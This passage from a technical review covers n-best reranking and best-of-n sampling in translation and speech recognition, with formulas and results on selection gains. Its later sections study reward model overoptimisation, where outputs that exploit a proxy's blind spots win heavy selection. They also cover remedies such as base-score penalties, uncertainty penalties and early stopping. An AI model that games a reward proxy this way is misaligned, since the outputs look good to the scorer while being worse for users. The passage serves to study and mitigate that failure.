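| From 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The last 90,000 candidates added a third as much to the oracle's BLEU as the first nine after the top choice. Hasan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the oracle's BLEU grows linearly with the logarithm of n, as it roughly did on the shorter Johns Hopkins lists when the same references were used to choose the oracle and to score it. They correctly argue that an oracle chosen by word errors can only understate the best possible BLEU, but a lower limit that levels off is not evidence that the best possible BLEU keeps rising.

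Reranking gained much less than the oracle. With 10,000 candidates, it raised BLEU on the development sentences by 1.6 points, from 36.1 to 37.7. With 60,000, the most that fit in the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory during tuning, it gained another 0.1. Applying the tuned weights to all 100,000 candidates brought no further gain, even on the sentences used for tuning. On the test sentences, the total gain was about 0.5 points over a baseline of 31.5. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop from 1.6 to 0.5, but the two sets also came from different years' evaluations, 2002 and 2005, and may have differed in other ways.

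### Too few good candidates or too weak a scorer

Hasan and colleagues give two explanations for the levelling-off at about 10,000 candidates. One is that good candidates become so rare further down the list that the list has to grow exponentially to keep the oracle improving. The other is that the scorer can't separate the good candidates from the bad.

The oracle's shrinking gains support the first explanation and may be enough to account for the levelling-off. By 10,000 candidates, the oracle had gained 8.3 points and reranking 1.6, or 19 per cent as much. Between 10,000 and 60,000, the oracle gained roughly 0.7 more, assuming its last 0.9 points were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and reranking gained 0.1, or about 14 per cent as much. These figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, so the two shares could easily be the same. A scorer that always captured about a fifth of the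 available gain would also have levelled off, without getting any worse on long lists.

The second explanation concerns why it secured only a fifth of the oracle's gain. A fifth is probably too low, because the oracle chose and graded by the same references, which inflates its gain. Hasan and colleagues added the references themselves to the lists and found that the scorer ranked fewer than a quarter of them first. They take this as a strong sign that the scorer was too weak. The evidence may be weaker than it looks, because they don't say whether a sentence's four references went into the list together. If they did, and each counted separately, even a perfect scorer could have ranked no more than a quarter of them first. Human translations also differ from machine output in style, so a scorer could underrate them and still be good at comparing machine translations with each other.

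In *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists* (1994), Rayner, Carter and colleagues at SRI, a research institute in California, reranked lists of ten candidates for 1,001 spoken enquiries about air travel and examined the scorer's failures one by one. The correct sentence was not ranked first in 34 per cent of cases, was missing from the top five in 19 per cent and was missing from the top ten in 16 per cent. Going from one candidate to five therefore increased the share of lists containing the correct sentence by 15 percentage points, but going from five to ten added only 3.

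Their scorer combined the recogniser's score with evidence from word sequences and from a grammatical analysis. Counting harmless variants such as "all of the" for "all the" as correct, it reduced the share of wrong sentences from 28.8 to 22.8 per cent. A perfect choice would have reached 14.0, so the scorer achieved about 40 per cent of the possible gain. That left 88 enquiries for which the list had contained an acceptable sentence and the scorer had picked an unacceptable one. Rayner and colleagues sorted these by cause:

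- In 44 cases the grammar was at fault, usually because it didn't cover the correct sentence.
- In 21 cases the scorer had the information it needed and did not use it.
- In 14 cases nothing in the sentence could have settled the matter, for example when "Minneapolis" replaced "Indianapolis".
- The other 9 were unclear.

They estimated that repairs to the scorer could raise the share of the possible gain it captured from 40 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent. So on this task, most failures on the existing lists came from a scorer that people could see how to improve, while doubling the list from five to ten entries had brought little gain.

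More recent systems show the same gap between the best candidate in a list and the one a scorer picks. In neural translation, *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) reports oracles more than 10 BLEU points above the generator's first choice once lists had more than eight candidates. The first choice hardly improved when the search kept more than four partial translations. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system that chose among 17 candidates on several tasks. In speech recognition, the oracle reduced the word error rate by 32.1 points. With the same candidates, choosing by likelihood achieved 24.9 of those points and minimum Bayes risk selection achieved none. In speech translation, the oracle gained only 2.0 points, so even an excellent scorer could have gained little.

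### Lists against lattices in speech recognition

A lattice shows what an almost unlimited list would gain. Roark and colleagues trained and tested their perceptron on both lattices and n-best lists. On the training recordings, an oracle that always picked the transcript with the fewest errors had a word error rate of 20.8 per cent with 50 candidates, 19.7 with 100, 16.7 with 1,000 and 12.2 with full lattices.

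Two groups made similar comparisons in 2014 with a stronger scorer, a neural language model that uses all the preceding words. *Efficient Lattice Rescoring Using Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, used three hours of telephone conversations. *Lattice Decoding and Rescoring with Long-Span Neural Network Language Models*, by Sundermeyer, Tüske and colleagues, used French speech, mainly from broadcasts. The table gives word error rates from all three studies.

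| Recordings and scorer | Recogniser alone | 50 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, perceptron, 2002 set | 39.2 | | | 38.0 | | 37.9 |
| Telephone, perceptron, 2003 set | 38.2 | | | 37.2 | | 36.9 |
| The same after an added pass | 36.4 | | | 35.7 | | 35.7 |
| Telephone, neural model | 16.7 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| French, neural model | 16.4 | | 14.8 | 14.7 | | 14.6 |

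The perceptron lost at most 0.3 points by using lists of 1,000 candidates instead of lattices. With the log-likelihood method, Roark and colleagues found no loss on the 2002 recordings, and lists did 0.1 points better on the 2003 set. Lists also cut the perceptron's training time from 7.1 hours per pass to 3.4. Shorter lists reduced accuracy in their experiments, and their earlier paper had already reported worse results with 100 candidates and worse still with 50.

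With the neural models, nearly all the gain came from the first 50 or 100 candidates. A typical lattice in the French system contained about 10^35 paths, yet searching it reduced the error rate by only 0.1 points compared with reranking a list of 1,000 candidates. This search had to be approximate because the model depends on all the preceding words. Liu, Wang and colleagues also had to use an approximate search, which probably explains why their lattice result was slightly worse than their result with 100 candidates.

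Lattices had a clearer advantage when a system used the candidates as evidence about one another, as minimum Bayes risk selection does. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) described a method that adds up the probabilities of all the lattice paths containing a given word at a given point, then picks the most probable word at each point. On telephone conversations, the recogniser alone had a word error rate of 38.5 per cent. Minimising the expected word error over lists of up to 300 candidates reduced the rate to 37.9 per cent, and using 1,000 candidates brought no significant further improvement. The lattice method reduced it to 37.3 per cent.

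Mangu and colleagues then computed the word probabilities from the lattice but let the program choose only sentences on the list. The error rate was 37.6 per cent, so half of the lattice's advantage came from better probabilities and half from having more sentences to choose from. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined word probabilities across each list in this way. The error rate kept falling, from 15.4 per cent with 50 candidates to 15.0 with 10,000, although the best single candidate stopped improving at 100.

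Utterance length also matters. On radio and television news, where utterances averaged 17 words instead of 8, the list method lowered the recogniser's error rate only from 33.1 to 33.0 per cent, while the lattice method lowered it to 32.5. Mangu and colleagues explain that the number of possible sentences grows roughly exponentially with length, so a list of fixed size covers a smaller share of them. If every position had two plausible words, a list of 300 could hold all 256 versions of an 8-word utterance, but only about 0.2 per cent of the 131,072 versions of a 17-word one.

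Another experiment on broadcast news needed very long lists to get the full benefit of a larger language model. In *A Fast Re-scoring Strategy to Capture Long-Distance Dependencies*, Deoras, Mikolov and Church (2011) rescored lattices with a larger n-gram model, which allows an exact search, and reduced the word error rate from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent. To get the same reduction from lists, they needed an average of 228,000 candidates per utterance. When they started from the larger model and rescored with neural models, they needed about 34,000 candidates to reduce the error rate from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

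These numbers are partly due to how they prepared the data. The recordings were badly divided into sentences, and the program treated pauses and hesitations as ordinary words, so many candidates could differ only in where somebody paused. Matching the full gain is also a harder test than getting most of it. But Deoras and colleagues identify a more general problem, that a list is biased toward the weaker model that produced it. On a different task, they compared the order of candidates before and after rescoring, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical. It was 0.41 when a language model using two preceding words replaced one using a single word, and 0.33 with a still stronger combination. When the two orders differ this much, the candidate that scores best after rescoring may be so far down the original ranking that a short list leaves it out.

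### How much selection can gain

A simple model shows why gains shrink even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that the candidates for an input are independent and that their quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let z be a candidate's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. If the two are jointly normal, the quality of a candidate is

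q = μ + ρσz + u

where u is the part of quality that has nothing to do with the score. It averages zero for every value of z. The scorer picks the candidate with the highest z, and since that choice depends only on z, u still averages zero for the winner. The expected gain over a random candidate is therefore

ρσ × E[max(z₁, …, zₙ)]

The last factor is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. For a rather weak scorer, with ρ = 0.3, the gains are as follows.

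| Candidates | Expected maximum | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16σ |

If readers grade translations from 0 to 100 and σ is 10 points, choosing among 10 candidates gains 4.6 points on average, and choosing among 10,000 gains 11.6, about two and a half times as much. Improving the scorer can help more than adding candidates. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 with 100 candidates gives a gain of 1.00σ, slightly more than keeping ρ at 0.3 and generating 1,000.

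The model implies that a scorer achieves a fraction ρ of the oracle's gain at every list length, because an oracle that ranks by true quality has ρ = 1. The development results of Hasan and colleagues fit this fairly well, since their scorer achieved 19 per cent of the oracle's gain with 10,000 candidates and about the same share with 60,000. However, they measured gains from the generator's first choice rather than from a random candidate, so ρ in their experiment may not have been 0.19.

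N-best lists violate the model's assumption that candidates are independent. Neighbouring candidates share most of their words, so a thousand of them are worth less than a thousand independent ones. The lists are also ordered by base score, so later candidates tend to be worse. *Improving Multilingual ASR in the Wild Using Simple N-best Re-ranking* (2024) shows how strong this ordering effect can be in speech recognition. The spoken language was not given to the recogniser, and each candidate was a transcript in a different possible language. Two candidates gave 61 per cent of the gain from ten with one recogniser and 75 per cent with another, while the model predicts 37 per cent. The second most likely language is presumably the right one far more often than the tenth.

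Gains don't always fade so early. *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that a neural scorer's relative reduction in word error rate kept growing as lists went from 4 to 32 candidates. At 32, the reduction was 8.2 per cent on one set of recordings and 6.8 per cent on another. The scorer was trained each time on lists as long as those it rescored, and the oracle error rate was still falling.

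Best-of-n sampling draws independent samples, as the formula assumes, so it gives the formula a fairer test. The formula predicts that 8 samples should achieve 44 per cent of the gain from 1,024. Tan and colleagues give English–Chinese results at both sample sizes for Qwen models of four sizes, using three learned measures that were not used for selection. By those measures, 8 samples achieved between 56 and 89 per cent of the gain. Returns therefore diminish faster than the formula predicts, even with independent samples. The assumption of a bell curve is a likely cause, because a translation can be much worse than average but not much better than correct. The scorer may also find it harder to separate two good translations than a good one from a bad one, which would lower ρ among the top candidates, where the choice is made.

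In the same experiments, BLEU averaged over six language pairs rose up to about 16 to 32 samples and then fell slightly. The model can't produce this fall if ρ is positive and constant, because the expected maximum and the expected quality then both grow with n.

Since late samples add so little, a program can often stop early. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) draw translations eight at a time, up to 512, and stop when the best score has changed by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches. With CometKiwi as the scorer and a window of eight batches, stopping early made the whole process about four times as fast for TranslateGemma, a language model specialised in translation. The average CometKiwi score of the chosen translations fell from 0.838 to 0.833, and their MetricX error rose only from 3.14 to 3.15. The loss was larger for Qwen3, a general-purpose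 model that translates less well, whose MetricX error rose from 4.96 to 5.13.

Chen and colleagues also used a separate language model to mark errors in the translations. For TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2, another translation model, the translations chosen after stopping early got better average grades than those chosen from all 512 samples. The extra samples raised the scorer's own score but, by this measure, made the translations slightly worse.

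## When more samples make a reward model's choice worse

In the normal model described earlier, expected quality rises with the score at every level, so choosing from more candidates never makes the expected result worse. Overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, requires a different relation between the two. Let g(s) be the average gold score of the generator's answers with a proxy score of s. The highest of n proxy scores tends to rise with n, and the expected gold score of the chosen answer is the average of g over the values this highest score can take. If g never falls as s increases, more samples never lower the expected gold score. For it to decline, g must fall somewhere near the top of the range, so that answers with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than those with somewhat lower ones.

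A reward model can have this fault without anyone noticing, because such answers are rare in the generator's ordinary output. Selection makes them common.

### How far selection moves from the generator

The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If πₙ(y | x) is the probability that best-of-n sampling returns answer y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the generator produces it in one draw, the divergence is

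Σ πₙ(y | x) × log(πₙ(y | x) / π(y | x)), with the sum over all answers y

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Papers on best-of-n sampling usually give it as

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.835. For n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.909. About 60 times as many samples therefore give only about three times the divergence.

The formula is easy to derive if every answer has a different reward and is too rare to be drawn twice. Best-of-n sampling is then n × F^(n − 1) times as likely as a single draw to return an answer that beats a share F of the generator's answers. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F. For the best of n draws, log F averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

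Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n sampling returns the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the earlier example with four translations of "er geht ja nicht nach hause", the true divergence is 1.35 at n = 16 and never exceeds 3.91, because the translation with the highest score has a probability of 0.02.

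If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a long answer, δ may be well under one in a billion, so the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002. According to Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, no two have the same reward, and the distribution of rewards is continuous with no gaps. A real language model can only approach these conditions, and the difference matters for one-word answers but hardly at all for long ones.

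Mroueh also proves that if the rewards have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the proxy score can rise by at most

σ × √(2 × divergence)

where σ measures the spread of the generator's rewards. At n = 16 the limit is 1.92σ, and the actual gain for a bell curve is 1.77σ. For this reason researchers often plot results against the square root of the divergence instead of n.

Choosing the best of n answers can make any one kind of answer at most n times as common. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains something the reward model overrates, and that such an answer always wins. It then appears in 0.16 per cent of the results with n = 16, and in 9.5 per cent with n = 1,000. A reward model that is accurate on average over ordinary answers can therefore still fail badly when n is large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* If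 all one knows is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's answers, the guarantee for best-of-n sampling has a critical n, beyond which performance can get worse.

### The first systematic measurement

Measuring the decline with human readers would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. Each proxy then chose among up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and the large model graded the choice. The workshop's experiment with held-out references also used separate measures to choose and judge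 outputs.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the following curve fitted the gain over a single sample:

gain = d × (α − βd)

α is the slope at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

| n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
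| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Such a curve is very flat near its peak, so a researcher who stopped at 1,000 samples in this example might easily mistake the small drop for a plateau.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, and the new results matched it. That makes the curve more convincing than if they had chosen its form afterwards, although they have no derivation for it.

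Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and β fell as the model grew, so larger reward models allowed more selection before the gold score declined. Training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

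The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and the gold score varies much less regularly on single prompts. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it chose a tornado, described as a swirling cloud of air, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 samples it chose a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

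Gao and colleagues describe four ways in which a proxy can mislead. The first is independent noise, as in the earlier model of a translation's score as q + e. If q and e are both normally distributed, noise makes selection less effective but the gold score still rises, so noise cannot explain the decline. The second is a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, so choosing answers by that feature does not make them better. They expect its effect to resemble that of noise. The third is that a generator might deliberately manipulate the proxy, but they considered their models too weak for that. The fourth is a relation that holds among ordinary answers but fails among extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a proxy that has learned only "longer is better" will keep rewarding length beyond that point. Gao and colleagues expect this failure to account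 for most of β, though they did not test that directly.

Their gold scorer was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and its labels were always consistent, unlike human labels. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-n sampling got worse once n exceeded 16.

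### How many comparisons heavy selection needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. The possible answers have independent gold scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is suitable for any given prompt. The training data consist of M comparisons, and the divergence may not exceed K. No method of selection can then gain more than

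σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is Mroueh's limit. The other part follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are suitable for the new prompt, and the data contain no information about any other suitable answers. Even a scorer that had learned the exact order of those 2pM answers could only return the best of them. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows roughly as the square root of twice the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case within a constant factor of the limit.

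Adding comparisons therefore raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Allowing more divergence than log(pM) gives no further improvement, because there isn't enough data to support the finer choice.

This result assumes that an answer's score s is its expected gold score given the comparisons. Since g then rises with s by definition, choosing by s cannot cause a decline, and the gains level off as samples are added. The formula describes how much a well-made scorer could gain, and a real proxy that overrates unusual answers can achieve less.

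Aouad and colleagues took gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices, using up to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the gold gain at the best n for that proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this gain, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so at this size the data do not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. With consistent labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better than log M, by a statistically significant margin. Reversing about a third of the labels at random made all the fits slightly worse.

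Because the experiment evaluated each proxy at its best n, it tests only how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, not the switch between K and log M or how fast the gold score falls after the peak. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores also departed from a bell curve, with bad answers further below the average than good ones were above it.

### When wrong answers have the widest spread of scores

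For problems with a right answer, such as school mathematics, there is a simple account of how g can turn down. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the scores of the right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, the highest of many is roughly

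μ_c + σ_c × √(2 log n)

and the same holds for the wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. The means do not change with n, while the second term keeps growing. A reward model that gives right answers the higher average but wrong answers the wider spread will therefore do well with few samples and badly with many. The two maxima are level at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, n* is exp(1 / 0.32), or about 23. If the spreads differ by only 0.2, n* is about 270,000, so a small change in the reward model can determine whether anyone ever observes a decline.

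For the first case, suppose half the answers are right, the right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The share of answers at each score that are right is as follows.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 46% | 64% | 70% | 65% | 48% | 22% |

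This is the function g from the beginning of the section. Given one right and one wrong answer, the reward model scores the right one higher 72 per cent of the time, which would look respectable in a test on pairs. Best-of-n sampling raises accuracy from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent at n = 8. Accuracy is still close to that at n = 23 but falls below 40 per cent at n = 1,000. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale rather than the exact best n. It was close to the peak in their simulations, but here it is about three times the best n.

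The scorer's accuracy on pairs determines whether two samples are better than one, but the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers determine what happens as the number of samples grows. If a scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average but gives right answers a wider spread of scores, adding samples also makes results worse at first and better later.

Yano and colleagues tested six real reward models on mathematics and programming problems. They used 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. In some combinations accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while in others it rose slowly or levelled off. The explanation based on comparing right and wrong answers covers only problems with a right answer. It doesn't apply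 to an essay or a piece of advice, although g can start to fall there too.

### Why reranking studies mostly found a plateau

Hasan and colleagues found that the gains from reranking levelled off at about 10,000 translations, and the gains in the speech experiments levelled off much earlier. Neither set of results showed the marked decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Three differences might explain this: rerankers kept the base score as a feature, their lists held only candidates to which the generator assigned high probability, and their scorers were weak and linear.

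The last of these is the least likely. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the smallest proxies had the largest β, so weakness made the decline worse. Those proxies were all neural networks, which leaves open whether a linear scorer is safer. But when Liu, Wang and colleagues reranked speech with a neural language model, a strong, nonlinear scorer, their error rate showed the same plateau and did not rise even with 10,000 candidates.

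A restricted list offers some protection, since a new search with the tuned weights, as in Och's method, can find overrated sentences that were on no earlier list. But the French speech experiment removed most of the restriction by searching whole lattices, and the error rate still did not rise. The recogniser had already pruned from those lattices anything it scored as very unlikely. Older translation systems were also limited regardless of the list, because they assembled their output from phrases in the target language. They could hardly have switched to Chinese in the middle of an Icelandic sentence, as a Qwen model did for Tan and colleagues.

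The Johns Hopkins workshop provides the reverse case, in which the list was short but the base score had little influence. Translations were selected from a list of 1,000 by the tree fragments they shared with other candidates, and the generator's probabilities served only to weight these comparisons. Both BLEU and word error rate were clearly worse than for the generator's own first choice. This is a true counterexample from the older literature, and it occurred with probable candidates and a simple measure that used no neural network. The comparison covers only one candidate and 1,000, so it does not show where the decline began.

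These results suggest that the base score is the most important of the three. Rerankers tuned its weight on graded lists. The generator's first choice is on every list, however long, and a scorer that puts all its weight on the base score returns it, so well-chosen weights can never do worse on the tuning sentences than no reranking. If longer lists brought in candidates that the other features overrated, tuning could raise the weight of the base score. A reward model that isn't retrained as n grows has no such guarantee.

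The floor holds only for the tuning data and only if training finds suitable weights. Even with the original system's 12 features, which included the terms of the base score, the workshop's perceptron did worse on the test sentences than the generator's first choices. Some of the plateaus may also hide small declines. The workshop's test set was too small to reveal a drop of a few tenths of a BLEU point. Few groups tested more than 1,000 candidates, and at 1,000 a curve like the invented one above has lost only a twentieth of its peak gain. No experiment has varied the three conditions one at a time on the same task, so the ranking of the explanations rests on comparisons between quite different systems.

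### Putting the base score back

The obvious remedy is to make best-of-n sampling more like reranking. Regularised best-of-n sampling, which Jinnai and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses the answer with the highest value of

r(x, y) − β × (divergence from the generator of a system that always returns y)

Here β is a weight that the developer chooses, unrelated to the β of the curve above. A system that always returns y has πₙ(y | x) = 1, so its divergence is log(1 / π(y | x)), which is minus the base score. The rule is therefore

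argmax of r(x, y) + β × log π(y | x)

This is reranking with two features, the reward and the base score. In the German example with β = 1, it returns "he is not going home", the same choice as in the table of totals.

Ichihara and colleagues explain why such a penalty guards against reward hacking. Applying the penalty amounts to assuming that an answer's reward may be too high by as much as β × log(1 / π(y | x)), and choosing the answer with the highest worst-case reward. With β = 1, the reward of "he never returns home" might be too high by 3.91, which would leave a true reward of −1.41. The reward of the correct translation might be too high by only 1.20, leaving 0.30. However, their formal guarantee applies to a version that chooses at random from a distribution, not directly to this rule.

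The random version is the true optimum under a divergence penalty. If a system may spread its answers over a distribution, the one that maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence is, as Beirami and colleagues write it, proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

For the German example with β = 1, this gives the correct translation a probability of 56 per cent, "he is not home" 31 per cent, "he never returns home" 10 per cent and "it goes not to house" 3 per cent. Its expected reward minus the divergence is 0.88. Always returning the correct translation achieves 0.30, because the generator produces that translation only 30 per cent of the time and the divergence is therefore large. Adding the base score picks the most probable answer under the optimal distribution, whereas the optimal policy samples from that distribution. A user who wants the single best translation may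 well prefer the most probable answer, but a theorem about sampling from the optimal distribution does not necessarily apply to picking its most probable answer.

Soft best-of-n sampling approximates the optimal distribution by drawing n answers and picking one at random with weights proportional to exp(r / β). The weights must omit the base score because the draws already favour probable answers, so including it would count the generator's probabilities twice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, with 75 candidate actions per decision. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

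Length makes the base score harder to use than it was in speech recognition, because answers to an open question vary in length more than candidate transcripts of one recording do. If the log-probability averages −1.4 per word, a 100-word answer has a base score of −140 and a 200-word answer has −280. Unless β is very small, this difference outweighs the reward and the rule selects short answers. Ichihara and colleagues found that a simpler rule, which uses sentence length in place of the divergence, did as well as the earlier regularised methods or better. The base score may therefore help partly by controlling length.

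Gao and colleagues tested a related method, training the generator by reinforcement learning to get high rewards. Adding a divergence penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and had the same effect as stopping the training sooner. They warn that this may depend on their settings. A penalty on training also differs from a base score used to choose among finished answers.

Other penalties aim to prevent the decline. Huang and colleagues use one that grows with the square of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, and prove that beyond a certain point their method neither gains nor loses from more samples. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that in practice ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n mostly did better than this method or needed fewer samples. They measure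 success by how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the generator, and prove that best-of-n sampling is optimal by that measure with the right n, though it still fails when n is too large. Their own variant penalises only the part of an answer's probability that exceeds M times its original value, where M is now a limit set by the developer, and its performance provably does not decline as n grows. On this view, such penalties mainly protect a developer who does not know the right n.

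### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

A low base score is a crude sign that a reward may be wrong. An unusual answer can be one that the reward model grades perfectly well, and a fairly probable one can still confuse it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the doubt about each answer more directly. They train a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers for typical answers from the generator. On an answer unlike those, the second network makes larger errors, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward:

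adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)²

This scoring is pessimistic because it gives lower scores to answers that the reward model has little basis for judging. Training the second network requires no human labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The generator was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

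| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. More surprisingly, the last row shows that ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer worked better than the combination on the other two sets. The reward model's scores were evidently unreliable on those problems, and avoiding atypical answers helped more than using the scores did. The results support pessimism as a defence against a bad reward model, but give less evidence about how much it would improve results with a good one.

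When the second network had to reproduce the reward model's own features, the best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 81.0 per cent. In the same series of runs, it was 74.9 per cent when the second network had to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network instead. An answer can be unfamiliar in ways that do not affect the reward, and a random network responds to those as well.

### Choosing n and stopping early

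The cheapest remedy is not to draw so many samples. A developer with gold grades for some prompts can find the best n from a single large pool of answers. If the pool contains N answers in ascending order of reward, the probability that the j-th is the best of a random n of them is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for every n up to N without drawing new samples. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to draw their curves. It needs gold grades for many answers per prompt, which a program can supply for mathematics but which would take human readers a long time for essays.

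A fixed n also cannot suit every prompt, because the crossover can come at 23 samples for one problem and at 270,000 for another. Yano and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require graded answers. As samples arrive, a program fits two bell curves to their rewards and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the other curve has the wider spread, the program computes n* from the two curves and stops once it has drawn that many samples. It always draws at least 32, because the approximation is unreliable below that. Chen and colleagues' stopping rule for translation instead waits until the best score stops improving. When a scorer overrates wrong answers, that score may keep improving while accuracy falls.

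They tested the rule with the reward model that showed the decline most often. On the sets of problems where more samples did harm, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n sampling and used far fewer samples. On the sets where accuracy rose steadily, it saved samples without improving accuracy, and stopping early on those sets can only lose possible gains. The rule also depends on correctly identifying which group of answers is right. If a reward model gives wrong answers the higher average, the program will treat them as right.

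## How different the candidates are from one another

The number of candidates is only a rough measure of how much choice a scorer has. A hundred translations that differ in a comma or an article may be less useful than three that differ in the verb. Diversity can mean at least three things. One is the number of distinct strings on the list. Another is the average distance between pairs of candidates, such as the number of word changes needed to turn one into the other. The third is how much each added candidate improves the oracle, and measuring this requires references or some other way to grade the candidates.

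These measures can give completely different results. An example again uses "er geht ja nicht nach hause", with "he is not going home" as the reference and three invented lists of four candidates each. Each list starts with "he is not home", which has one word error.

- List A adds "he is not house", "he is not at home" and "he is not to home".
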